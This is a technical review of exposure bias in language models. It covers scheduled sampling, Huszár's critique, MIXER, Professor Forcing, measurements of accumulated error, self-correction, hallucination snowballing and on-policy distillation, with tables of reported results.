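The worst-case bounds don't show how much worse a real language model performs when it runs on its own text. In 2015 and 2016, three groups of researchers assumed that the drop was large and changed their training methods to reduce it. All three used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary of it, the hidden state, from step to step. Researchers tried to measure the drop later, and their results still conflict.

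### Scheduled sampling

The simplest remedy is to feed the network some of its own words during training. Bengio and colleagues did this with scheduled sampling, which goes through each training sentence as follows:

1. The network reads the prefix so far and gives a probability to every possible next word.
2. The loss rises by −log of the probability of the real next word, as in teacher forcing.
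3. A coin flip decides which word joins the prefix. With probability r it is the real word. Otherwise it is a word drawn from the network's own probabilities.
4. The same steps follow for the next position.

With r = 1 this is teacher forcing, and with r = 0 the network runs entirely on its own words. An untrained network produces random words, so Bengio and colleagues started with r near 1 and lowered it as training went on. They suggested three schedules for r at training step i:

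- linear: r = max(r_min, k − c·i)
- exponential: r = k^i, with k < 1
- inverse sigmoid: r = k/(k + exp(i/k)), with k ≥ 1

The inverse sigmoid keeps r high for a while and then drops it fairly fast. With k = 1,000, r falls to 0.9 after about 4,700 steps, 0.5 after 6,900 and 0.1 after 9,100.

On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with human reference texts, and higher is better. A system that used scheduled sampling won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. A network that always received its own words as input during training scored only 11.2. Choosing between the correct words and the network's own words once per sentence, instead of once per word, did just as badly.

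The largest effect came in speech recognition. Here the network had to give each short slice of a recording one of 180 sound labels, and it saw its previous label as well as the audio. Bengio and colleagues measured the error rate twice, once with the correct previous label as input and once with the network's own:

| Share of correct labels in training | Error with correct previous labels | Error with its own labels |
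|---|---|---|
| All (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| 90%, falling to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| 25%, falling to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| None | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The network that scored best under training conditions performed worst in use. Neighbouring slices usually share a label, so under teacher forcing a network can do well by repeating the previous label and making little use of the audio. When it runs on its own labels, it repeats its mistakes in the same way. The two columns come from different test recordings, but a gap of 31 points is far too large for that to explain.

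Scheduled sampling added no training time for Bengio and colleagues, because a recurrent network already processes text word by word. Under teacher forcing, transformers process all positions of a training text at once. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the original method is inherently sequential, since each choice of word depends on the earlier ones, so a transformer trained with it loses the speed of parallel processing.

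### Huszár's objection

In step 2, the network's target is always the next word of the real sentence, whatever the prefix now contains. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the real sentence "I took a long walk". If the network has written "I took a walk", the fifth word of the real sentence is still "walk", so training pushes the network towards "I took a walk walk". DAgger avoids this problem because its expert responds to the state the learner has reached.

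Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the fault lies in the objective itself. Take sequences of two words. Let P_1 be the real distribution of the first word, P_2 the real distribution of the second word regardless of the first, and P_2|z its distribution when the first word is z. Q stands for the same quantities in the model. Up to a constant, scheduled sampling then minimises

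KL(P_1‖Q_1) + r · E[KL(P_2|z ‖ Q_2|z)] + (1 − r) · E[KL(P_2 ‖ Q_2|z)]

where z is a real first word in the middle term and the model's own first word in the last term. With r = 1 only the first two terms remain, and together they are the teacher-forcing objective. In the last term the model sees its own first word, but the target comes from a document that may have started with a different one. The best it can do there is to ignore z and predict P_2.

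Suppose every document is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model trained with teacher forcing learns this distribution exactly. If training always feeds the model its own first word (r = 0), the document's second word is "York" half the time whichever first word the model drew, so the model learns to give "York" probability 0.5 after "New". Half its outputs are then "New Angeles" or "Los York". If training feeds the true first word half the time (r = 0.5), the probability of "York" after "New" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a quarter of the outputs are wrong.

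More data and a bigger network don't help, because these wrong probabilities are the optimum of the training objective. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model to memorise which words are common at each position and ignore the words before them. Such a model would recover well from its mistakes, but only because the earlier words no longer affect its predictions. Bengio and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their speech network that was fed only its own labels.

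Whether the objection applies depends on the task. If the input fully determines the output, P_2 and P_2|z are the same and the extra term does no harm. Parsing, where the network turns a sentence into its grammatical tree, comes close to this because most sentences have one correct tree. Scheduled sampling raised the standard accuracy score for parsing from 86.5 to 88.1. The objection does apply to captioning, since a picture has many good captions. Huszár guessed that the captioning network still did well because training stopped before it reached the optimum.

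He also doubted that drift was the main cause of strange output. Teacher forcing minimises KL(P‖Q), which penalises omissions more heavily than implausible output. A model too simple to match the data will therefore spread its probability too widely and produce odd text, even at the first word. Minimising KL(Q‖P) would discourage this, but it requires the probability of the model's own sentences under the real distribution, which nobody knows for human text. If a teacher model replaces human text as the target, those probabilities are available.

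### MIXER and Professor Forcing

Ranzato and colleagues wanted to fix a second mismatch too. Teacher forcing scores single words, but people judge a translation or a summary as a whole. Their method, MIXER, combines teacher forcing with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of choices that led to an above-average reward:

1. Train the network by teacher forcing until it works reasonably well.
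2. For each training sentence, keep teacher forcing for all but the last two or three words, and let the network write those itself.
3. Score the finished sentence against the reference and compare the score with what a small predictor expected. If it is higher, raise the probability of the words that the network chose. If it is lower, reduce it.
4. Let the network write two or three more words of each sentence, and continue until it writes the whole sentence.

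The gradual start is essential. With about 10,000 possible words at each step, a random network almost never writes anything that earns a reward, and Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge. They compared MIXER with teacher forcing and with scheduled sampling, which they call Data as Demonstrator:

| Task and score | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
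| Writing headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the output. MIXER scored highest on every task, but it makes two changes to training. The network practises on its own words, and it trains directly on the score used in the test. The second change matters a lot. On the headline-generation task, MIXER trained on ROUGE reached a BLEU of 5.80, below the 8.16 of plain teacher forcing. So MIXER's higher scores in the table are weak evidence that exposure bias had held the other networks back.

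Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, worked on the hidden states and left the words alone. They ran the same network twice, once on real sequences and once on its own output, and trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the hidden states which run it was looking at. The first network then had two goals, to predict the next element and to make its two kinds of run indistinguishable:

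L = −log Q(real sequence) − log D(own run)

Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the states come from a run on real data. The model's self-written run needs no target word at each position, which avoids the "walk walk" problem. To keep the discriminator from being too weak or too strong, Lamb and colleagues used its signal only when its accuracy was above 75% and stopped updating it above 99%.

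Professor Forcing helped most when the output was much longer than the training sequences. For handwriting, the networks trained on 50 pen movements at a time and then produced 1,000. Volunteers preferred the Professor Forcing samples to the teacher forcing samples in 77% of 768 comparisons. On text, when the network wrote letter by letter, the method reduced the loss only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character and tripled the training time. It made no difference when the network wrote word by word.

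### Generalization and the structure of sentences

A better score after one of these remedies doesn't prove that drift caused the earlier, worse one, because any change that reduces overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) can raise test scores. Schmidt proposed that exposure bias is just a lack of generalization, judged by some measure other than the probability of held-out text. On this view, replacing some real words in the prefix is regularization, a way to reduce overfitting.

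The early experiments give this some support. Bengio and colleagues tried a version of scheduled sampling that used completely random words in place of the network's own. This can't have taught the network anything about its own mistakes, yet it raised the captioning score from 28.8 to 29.2, about a fifth of the full method's gain. For parsing, with only 40,000 training sentences, they said they couldn't tell whether the method had reduced overfitting or the mismatch. Lamb and colleagues also describe Professor Forcing as a regularizer. But overfitting doesn't explain the speech results, where the same change made the network much worse when it was given correct labels and much better when it was given its own.

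Schmidt thought translation was a poor place to study the problem because the source sentence keeps the output from drifting. But a popular argument that the problem exists came from translation, where the right half of a machine-translated sentence is usually worse than the left. Most researchers attributed this to errors propagating from left to right. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models to write translations backwards. If errors built up during generation, these models should do worse on the left half, which they write last.

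In English to German translation, the left half of the output scored higher than the right whether the model generated from left to right (BLEU of 7.90 against 6.60) or backward (7.11 against 6.45). The same was true for German to English and English to Chinese. In Japanese, the right half was better in both directions. Wu and colleagues attributed this to grammar. English usually puts the main subject first and adds details after it, while Japanese puts the modifiers first. Short word sequences are also more frequent and more predictable in the left half of English, German and Chinese sentences, and in the right half of Japanese ones.

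Wu and colleagues then fed the models the correct previous words during translation. This raised every score, and always helped more in whichever half the model wrote second. For English to Chinese, the gain was 1.70 points on the first half and 2.64 on the second. Errors therefore build up to some extent, but the left half of an English sentence is still the easier one when they can't build up. These gains probably overstate the harm, because the correct previous words also reveal the reference's phrasing, which BLEU rewards a model for matching, so a model that had started a good but different translation would also have gained.

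### Recovery from bad prefixes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) moved the test to free writing in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, and took the next 20 to 60 tokens either from the real article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, and they compared the quality of those tokens between the two conditions. If drift accumulates, the advantage of real prefixes should grow with prefix length.

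Scores were at most about 1% better with real prefixes than with the model's own, and the difference didn't grow with prefix length. Human raters gave the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 tokens the model had generated. The gap was somewhat larger, about 3%, in their ratings of how well the continuations fitted the prefixes, though a bad prefix is also harder to fit.

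To check that the test could detect damage, He and colleagues corrupted the real prefixes. Shuffling the words of a 60-token prefix lowered BLEU by about 10%, as did replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones. When the model continued a shuffled prefix, its later text got steadily better. They call this self-recovery and suspect that it offsets much of the harm from the model's own mistakes, which are much milder.

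This kind of test has a loophole, as He and colleagues point out. A model that ignores its prefix and draws each word independently would pass perfectly, though its text would be useless. By Huszár's argument, scheduled sampling pushes models in that direction.

He et al.'s second measure needs the true next-token probabilities, so they used the 16-layer transformer's probabilities as the truth. They generated a training set with it and trained a 4-layer transformer on that set by teacher forcing, which is effectively off-policy distillation. They then measured how far the small model's next-token probabilities were from the large model's, first on the small model's prefixes and then on the large model's, and divided the first distance by the second. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is always finite, the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.03. With shuffled prefixes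 it was about 1.9.

### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues used the same two quantities and came to the opposite conclusion. With their ℓ(s), the KL divergence from an oracle's next-token distribution to the model's, let ε be the model's average error per step on the oracle's prefixes and R its total error over l steps on its own prefixes. The excess accumulated error is

100% × (R − lε)/(lε)

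The excess of R over lε is zero if the model does as well on its own text as on the oracle's. Arora and colleagues treat lε as the smallest possible value of R, but in principle the excess can be negative, since a model may predict better on the simple text it tends to write.

Their oracle was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the model under test was the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 without fine-tuning. They had it continue 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens to a total length of up to 512 tokens. The excess was 61% when the model always took the most probable token, 70% with beam search (which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable), and 39% with plain random draws. Raising the temperature to 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, reduced it to 25%. The two methods that don't draw at random also produced far more repetition. Repeats made up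 90% of four-token sequences when the model always took the most probable token and 81% with beam search, compared with 19% with plain random draws and 3% in human text.

Perplexity, the usual test score for language models, doesn't detect this drift because it measures average error on real text. Arora and colleagues found that, across text lengths, perplexity correlated almost perfectly with ε (0.9997) but only weakly with R/l (0.40).

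They describe the total error as growing almost quadratically with length, as the worst-case bound for behaviour cloning allows. That fits the shape of the curve, but the error was far smaller than the worst case. An excess of 61% means the total error was 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, whereas the worst case at 512 tokens would be 512 times.

Both groups measured error on the model's own prefixes relative to error on the reference's, so their results can be set side by side:

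| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 16-layer transformer | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
| Model under test | 4-layer transformer, trained on the reference's text | GPT-2 before fine-tuning |
| Error measure | Jensen–Shannon divergence | KL from reference to model |
| Length in tokens | Prefixes of 20 to 100 | Up to 512 |
| Ratio with plain random draws | 1.01 to 1.03 | 1.39 |

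Text length accounts for some of the gap between the two results. Arora and colleagues found that the excess error rises almost linearly with length, which would put the error at token 60 roughly 9% above its level on reference text, up from 3% at token 20. But He and colleagues saw no rise over that range, so the results still conflict. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, since KL, unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has no upper limit. The choice of model may matter more. GPT-2 had not been trained on the oracle's text, so some of its error comes from differences in subject matter and style that ordinary teacher forcing on that text would have reduced. He and colleagues therefore ran the cleaner test of teacher forcing, but only Arora and colleagues tested long texts. Both studies used models much smaller than current ones.

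### The (1 − e)^n argument

People who worry about long outputs from large language models usually make a simpler argument. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded that models of this kind were doomed.

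This argument doesn't involve exposure bias, because a constant e means that a mistake leaves all later tokens as reliable as before. The decay comes from assuming that a single wrong token ruins the output and that nothing later can repair it. The formula also sets no lower limit on e. At e = 0.00007, about half of all 10,000-token texts would be free of errors.

Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only a few tokens are decisive. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and context largely determine:

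P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They argue that e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends mostly on k, the number of key tokens. As evidence that k is small, they cite a study by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, e_key is 1% and e_non is zero, the chance of a correct text is 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate.

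But if the share stays fixed at 9%, the chance still decays exponentially, only more slowly. A text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 key tokens, and the chance would be 0.01%. The decay stops being exponential only if k grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their model also has no term for mistakes that the text later corrects, although they mention such corrections as evidence against the original formula.

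### Planted errors in reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models correct themselves in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had seven open-weight models begin solving maths problems and stopped each after 100 tokens. Another model then planted an error in the unfinished solution, for instance by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued the solution with the error presented as part of its own output.

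In one case, the problem set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, calculated the wrong pay, then restated the problem's rate of 1.2 and corrected the figure.

Recovery varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, DeepSeek's R1 fell only from 96.4% correct to 89.3%, while Llama 3.3 fell from 96.4% to 43.1% and Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. R1 is by far the largest of the seven models, but size doesn't fully explain the differences. QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, got 66.4% right after an error in its own solution, well ahead of models twice its size. R1 and QwQ had both learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own output, as in MIXER.

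QwQ scored much lower, 24.0%, when it had to continue a solution that another model had begun. Silver and colleagues found that it often failed to resume its usual checking of its work when the earlier text was in an unfamiliar style, which is a very direct form of covariate shift. R1 showed almost no drop.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones models make themselves. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, studied models' own mistakes. Three older models attempted 500 harder GSM8K problems and then, in a second turn, could check and fix each wrong answer. DeepSeek's chat model, the most accurate of the three, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 27% and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. Li takes this as a sign that better models make deeper errors, but with only 30 errors from the best model, the difference could easily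 be chance. The result also doesn't contradict Silver and colleagues, who planted similar errors in every model. Li's models each faced only the problems they had already failed, and a strong model fails mostly the hard ones.

### Hallucination snowballing

A maths problem contains the information needed to spot a slip, but a model writing a biography from memory has nothing to check its claims against. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied what happens in this kind of writing after a hallucination, a fluent claim with no basis in fact. The term "snowballing" goes back to a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who described models that make a false statement early and then justify it, even though they can identify it as false when asked separately.

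Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long answers, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. He then compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio rose steadily with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71, so a mistake influences the next claim more in larger models.

The largest model is more accurate than the smallest after both supported and unsupported claims, so the paper's headline that bigger models are less reliable goes too far. After a supported claim, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported one. An unsupported claim therefore raises the error rate by about 6 percentage points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest. Part of the rise in the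 ratio is arithmetic, since a rate of 74% can't go up by more than a factor of 1.35. But a first error also multiplies the odds of another by more in the largest model, about 2.4 compared with 1.4 in the smallest.

Unsupported claims could also cluster because some topics are obscure, without one causing the next. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by repeating the comparison on answers that contained both kinds of claim, which helps but doesn't remove differences within an answer. He also found that the error rate rises over the course of an answer, proportionally more in larger models. As in translation, the later parts may simply be harder, since an answer about a person may well start with the best-known facts.

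He therefore also intervened during generation. A larger model processed the text as the smaller one wrote it. Wherever the two models diverged sharply, a program shifted the smaller one's probabilities away from tokens on which they disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping the average disagreement constant. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models from three families, which suggests that stopping early errors from spreading can prevent many later ones. But the program needed the larger model's probabilities at each of those steps, so some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge.

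Larger models recovered better in Silver and colleagues' experiment and snowballed more in Chakrabarti's, but the two findings are compatible. Silver and colleagues counted correct final answers, and by that absolute standard Chakrabarti's larger models also do better after a mistake. Chakrabarti's ratio measures how much worse a model gets relative to its own normal level. The settings also differ, and Chakrabarti's study excludes reasoning chains. An arithmetic slip contradicts the problem statement, which is still in the prefix, but an invented birth year need not contradict anything in a biography's prefix.

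## Distilling a language model on its own output

A teacher model can score any prefix, including one that contains the student's mistakes, so engineers can train the student on its own answers. They can also minimise KL(Q‖P), the objective that Huszár preferred.

### The two losses

In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the training text, and in on-policy distillation the student does. With p for the teacher's next-token probabilities, q for the student's, and y_<t for the prompt and all tokens before token t, the standard losses are

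off-policy: Σ_t E[KL(p(·|y_<t) ‖ q(·|y_<t))], with y written by the teacher

on-policy: Σ_t E[KL(q(·|y_<t) ‖ p(·|y_<t))], with y written by the student

By the chain rule for KL, they equal KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) over whole answers. An off-policy training step works like teacher forcing:

1. Take a stored answer that the teacher wrote to a training prompt.
2. Run the student over the whole answer in one parallel pass to get its probabilities at every position.
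3. At each position, compute the KL from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. If only the teacher's text is available, use −log q of the token the teacher chose.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the total.

An on-policy step changes who writes:

1. Let the student write an answer to a prompt, token by token.
2. Run the teacher over the finished answer in one parallel pass. The teacher writes nothing itself.
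3. Compare the two models at each position. For the token y_t that the student chose, the signal is r_t = log p(y_t) − log q(y_t).
4. Adjust the student's weights, treating the text as fixed, and discard the answer.

If the student gave a token it generated probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, r_t is −2.3 and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, r_t is +0.4 and the update makes it more likely.

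Many implementations take a shortcut in step 4. The exact gradient of KL(Q‖P) adds the signals of all later tokens to each token's own, because an early choice determines which states the student reaches afterwards:

exact update: Σ_t (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T) · ∇log q(y_t)

usual update: Σ_t r_t · ∇log q(y_t)

*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the short form, following *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Like DAgger, this form does not penalize a token that the teacher rates as acceptable, even if it leads to errors in every later token.

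The short update is also more stable. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, trained a teacher and a student to walk towards different targets on a plane, then distilled the teacher into the student. Both updates worked when the targets were 30 or 45 degrees apart. From 60 degrees on, the student's later steps took it into regions where the teacher's signals were unreliable. Only the short update stayed stable there, because the exact update passed that noise back to the early steps.

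### Generalized knowledge distillation, MiniLLM and self-distillation

The source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduces generalized knowledge distillation, which makes both adjustable. A setting λ fixes the share of training answers that the student writes, and the rest come from a fixed dataset. The engineer also chooses the divergence. In one test, the teacher had the same architecture as the student and had been fine-tuned on GSM8K school math problems to 20.5% accuracy, while the student started at 14.4%. The distilled students became more accurate than their teacher, and those trained only on their own answers (λ = 1) did best.

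In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimise KL(Q‖P) over whole answers because, as Huszár argued, a model too small to match its target spreads its probability too widely under KL(P‖Q). They report more precise answers, better results on long texts and lower exposure bias than with standard distillation.

*LLMR* (2024) measured the excess accumulated error of distilled students, using the teacher as the oracle. Students trained with forward or reverse KL had a high excess, and training with a reward computed from the teacher reduced it. The excess is a ratio, though, so it can also fall because a student does worse on the teacher's prefixes. Suppose one student has an error of 0.20 per token on the teacher's prefixes and 0.30 on its own, and another has 0.25 and 0.30. The excess is 50% for the first and 20% for the second, but both have the same error when generating their own text.

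A newer form needs no second model. In on-policy self-distillation, the same network acts as student and teacher, and only the teacher's copy gets a reference solution y* along with the question:

loss = (1/N) Σ_n KL(q(·|y_<n, y*) ‖ q(·|y_<n)), with y written by the student and no updates through the first term

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied it to three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The mathematics scores in the table average three competition tests, and the coding scores come from LiveCodeBench, after the same training on mathematics alone:

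| Model size (billion parameters) | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Coding before | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 32.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 61.7 | 63.7 | 53.5 | 45.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the mathematics scores at all three sizes, so training on the student's own text does help in mathematics. The smallest model gained 5 points in mathematics but lost 14 in coding.

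### Accuracy and compute

The best-known figures for on-policy distillation compare it with reinforcement learning. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a model reached 70% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition with 30 problems a year, after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gets one signal per finished answer and distillation gets one per token, so a tenfold saving in GPU hours is plausible. These figures don't compare on-policy with off-policy distillation.

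Liang and colleagues did compare those two. In one setting the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its teachers were versions of the same model improved by reinforcement learning. In the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics and coding tests, and compute is in units of 10^18 operations:

| | Same-size student: accuracy | Compute | Much smaller student: accuracy | Compute |
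|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 34.9 | | 22.7 | |
| Off-policy | 58.1 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 19.9 |
| On-policy | 59.3 | 4.1 | 37.2 | 5.0 |
| Teacher | 57.5 | | 65.9 | |

For the same-size student, the two methods are about equal. On-policy training's small lead comes from one coding test, and off-policy training is slightly ahead on the other five. For the much smaller student, on-policy training scores 7 points higher. This fits Foster and colleagues' result that interactive training has no general advantage when the student can represent its teacher, though two settings are weak evidence for it.

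The compute column seems to conflict with *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, where on-policy training took 9.7 times as long per step as a method that uses stored teacher text. The two studies measure different things. Seconds per step include the student's slow, token-by-token generation but not the work of writing the stored text. Liang and colleagues count operations over the whole process, presumably including the larger teacher's generation of its answers. Off-policy training takes much less compute if the teacher's answers already exist, but it may not if they have to be generated first.

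Another way to reduce computation is to reuse the student's earlier outputs. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024) observed in *DistiLLM* that training on student-generated text had sharply increased the computation needed for distillation. Their method reuses this text more efficiently. It also mixes a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's inside the KL, much as Rohatgi and colleagues later did. Ko and colleagues report training up to 4.3 times as fast as other recent methods.

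### When the teacher continues the student's text

On-policy distillation fixes the student's mismatch between training and generation but creates one for the teacher, which must judge text it would not have written. The theory of DAgger left open whether a language model can act as an expert that recovers from bad states. Several groups tested this in 2026 by having one model finish text that another had begun.

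Zu, Zhao and colleagues (*O2PD*, November 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Alone, the student, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 73.8%, and the teacher, with 4 billion, solved 85.8%. They then cut each model's answers off at various points and had the other model finish them. The student did better the more of the answer the teacher had written, while the teacher did worse the more the student had written.

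Part of this fall is built into the experiment. When the student has written the whole answer, the teacher's score is the student's 73.8%, however good the teacher is at repairs. A fall of 12 points from one end to the other is therefore unavoidable, and it doesn't show that the teacher's next-token probabilities become useless along the way.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, added a control by also testing the teacher on prefixes it had written itself. They used AIME problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion. As the student's prefix grew, the teacher finished fewer problems correctly and gave a lower probability to its most likely next token. It stayed much more confident on its own prefixes of the same kind. Results from on-policy training improved as answers lengthened from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around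 16,000 and were worse at 39,000.

Their explanation is right that a teacher with a flat distribution gives nearly the same signal for every token, but wrong that the remaining update therefore reinforces whatever the student already prefers. If p is flat, minimising KL(q‖p) makes q flat too, which pushes the student towards random choices. Their bound on the strength of the teacher's signal is also too loose to be of much use. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it stays above 100 until the teacher's entropy exceeds about 6 nats, which is far more uncertainty than a model normally shows even about a muddled text.

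Wang, Luo and colleagues separated the student's answers into those that ended correctly and those that didn't. As the prefix grew, the teacher's chance of completing the solution correctly fell markedly on the incorrect answers but stayed level or rose on the correct ones. If the student's unfamiliar style were the main problem, the teacher should have struggled with both. Mistakes in the student's text therefore seem to matter more than its unfamiliar style, at least when teacher and student come from the same model.

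*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang and colleagues) reports two measurements as evidence that the teacher is mismatched to student-written text. The first is that the student gives its own tokens higher probability than the teacher does. This doesn't show a mismatch, because the average of log q − log p over the student's own tokens, where q is the student and p is the teacher, is KL(q‖p), which is positive for any two models that differ. The second is better evidence, because it shows that the teacher's next-token distributions on student text and on its own text move further apart as the text gets longer.

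Zu and colleagues found that the KL divergence between teacher and student along the student's answers is highest near the start and declines towards the end, both before and after training. If errors simply compounded, it should grow. One likely reason for the decline is that after a few thousand tokens both models are conditioning on the same long argument, which largely determines what comes next, so they may agree because they are continuing the same mistake.

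### Training on problems the student fails

That possibility matters most when the student is usually wrong. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) started with 8,000 problems and selected 1,034 that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved at most three times in four. It trained the student on 904 of these with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using full fine-tuning and several lighter methods that leave the student's weights unchanged and steer it with small added modules.

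The KL divergence to the teacher fell throughout training, but accuracy on AIME 2024 did not rise in any configuration. The same training code did raise the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter student, trained on GSM8K problems that were not selected for failures, from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test problems.

Yang and colleagues stress that all eight configurations they counted got worse, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times if the eight were independent. They aren't quite independent, because they were compared with the same untouched student on the same 30 problems, and a lucky score for that student makes every configuration compared with it look worse. The untouched student scored 46.7% in one run and 40.0% in two others, and three repeats of one training configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The experiment is good evidence that a falling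 KL need not bring better answers, but weak evidence that the training does harm.

The proposed mechanism is that the teacher continues the error. Suppose a 3,000-token answer goes wrong at token 300. The prefix is still correct at that point, so the teacher can assign the bad token a low probability, which is the correction the student needs. For the remaining 2,700 tokens, the teacher predicts how a text containing that error would continue, and the student learns to imitate those predictions. The loss weights all these positions equally.

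The students had enough capacity, since showing the untouched student a worked solution raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on the problems it didn't already solve reliably. But in a single run, training it to directly imitate reference solutions lowered its AIME score by 11.7 points, so replacing the teacher's continuations with correct ones was not an easy fix either.

### Windows, gates and backtracking

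If the early part of an answer carries the useful corrections, the student can stop writing early. Reinforcement learning needs a finished answer to score, but the token-by-token signals of distillation are available from the first token. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed window, in which the student writes and trains on only the first part of an answer, and a growing one, which lengthens at regular intervals:

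window at step k = min(T, H_0 + ΔH · ⌊k/Δk⌋)

Here H_0 is the first window, ΔH the increase and Δk the number of training steps between increases. In both pairs below, teacher and student had 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over three competition tests, in which the students wrote full answers:

| Training text | First pair: accuracy | Hours | Second pair: accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
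| Full answers | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
| Growing window | 55.1 | 10.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |
| First 50% of maximum length | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| First 25% | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

Accuracy barely changes, and training is up to seven times faster. This could be because the teacher's late signals are unreliable or because they are merely redundant.

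There is evidence both that late signals in an answer are redundant and that they are harmful. Zu and colleagues found that a student trained on only the first 20% of each answer also came to agree better with the teacher on the remaining 80%, which suggests redundancy. But training on only the last 20% gave worse results than training on the whole answer, and training on the whole answer gave worse results than training on the first 20%, which fits late signals being harmful.

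Liang and colleagues choose the window during training. They let a few answers run to full length in the background and compute the direction in which the full text would move the student's weights. They then use the shortest window whose update points in roughly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.707. At that value, the part of the update along the full-length direction is as large as the part perpendicular to it. The windows range from 64 to 2,048 tokens, and the maximum answer length is 8,192. In the two settings in the earlier table, this method raised accuracy to 60.9 and 40.3 and cut compute to 1.2 in both. The rule takes the full-length update as its target, which makes sense only if the signals late in the text are mostly redundant rather than wrong.

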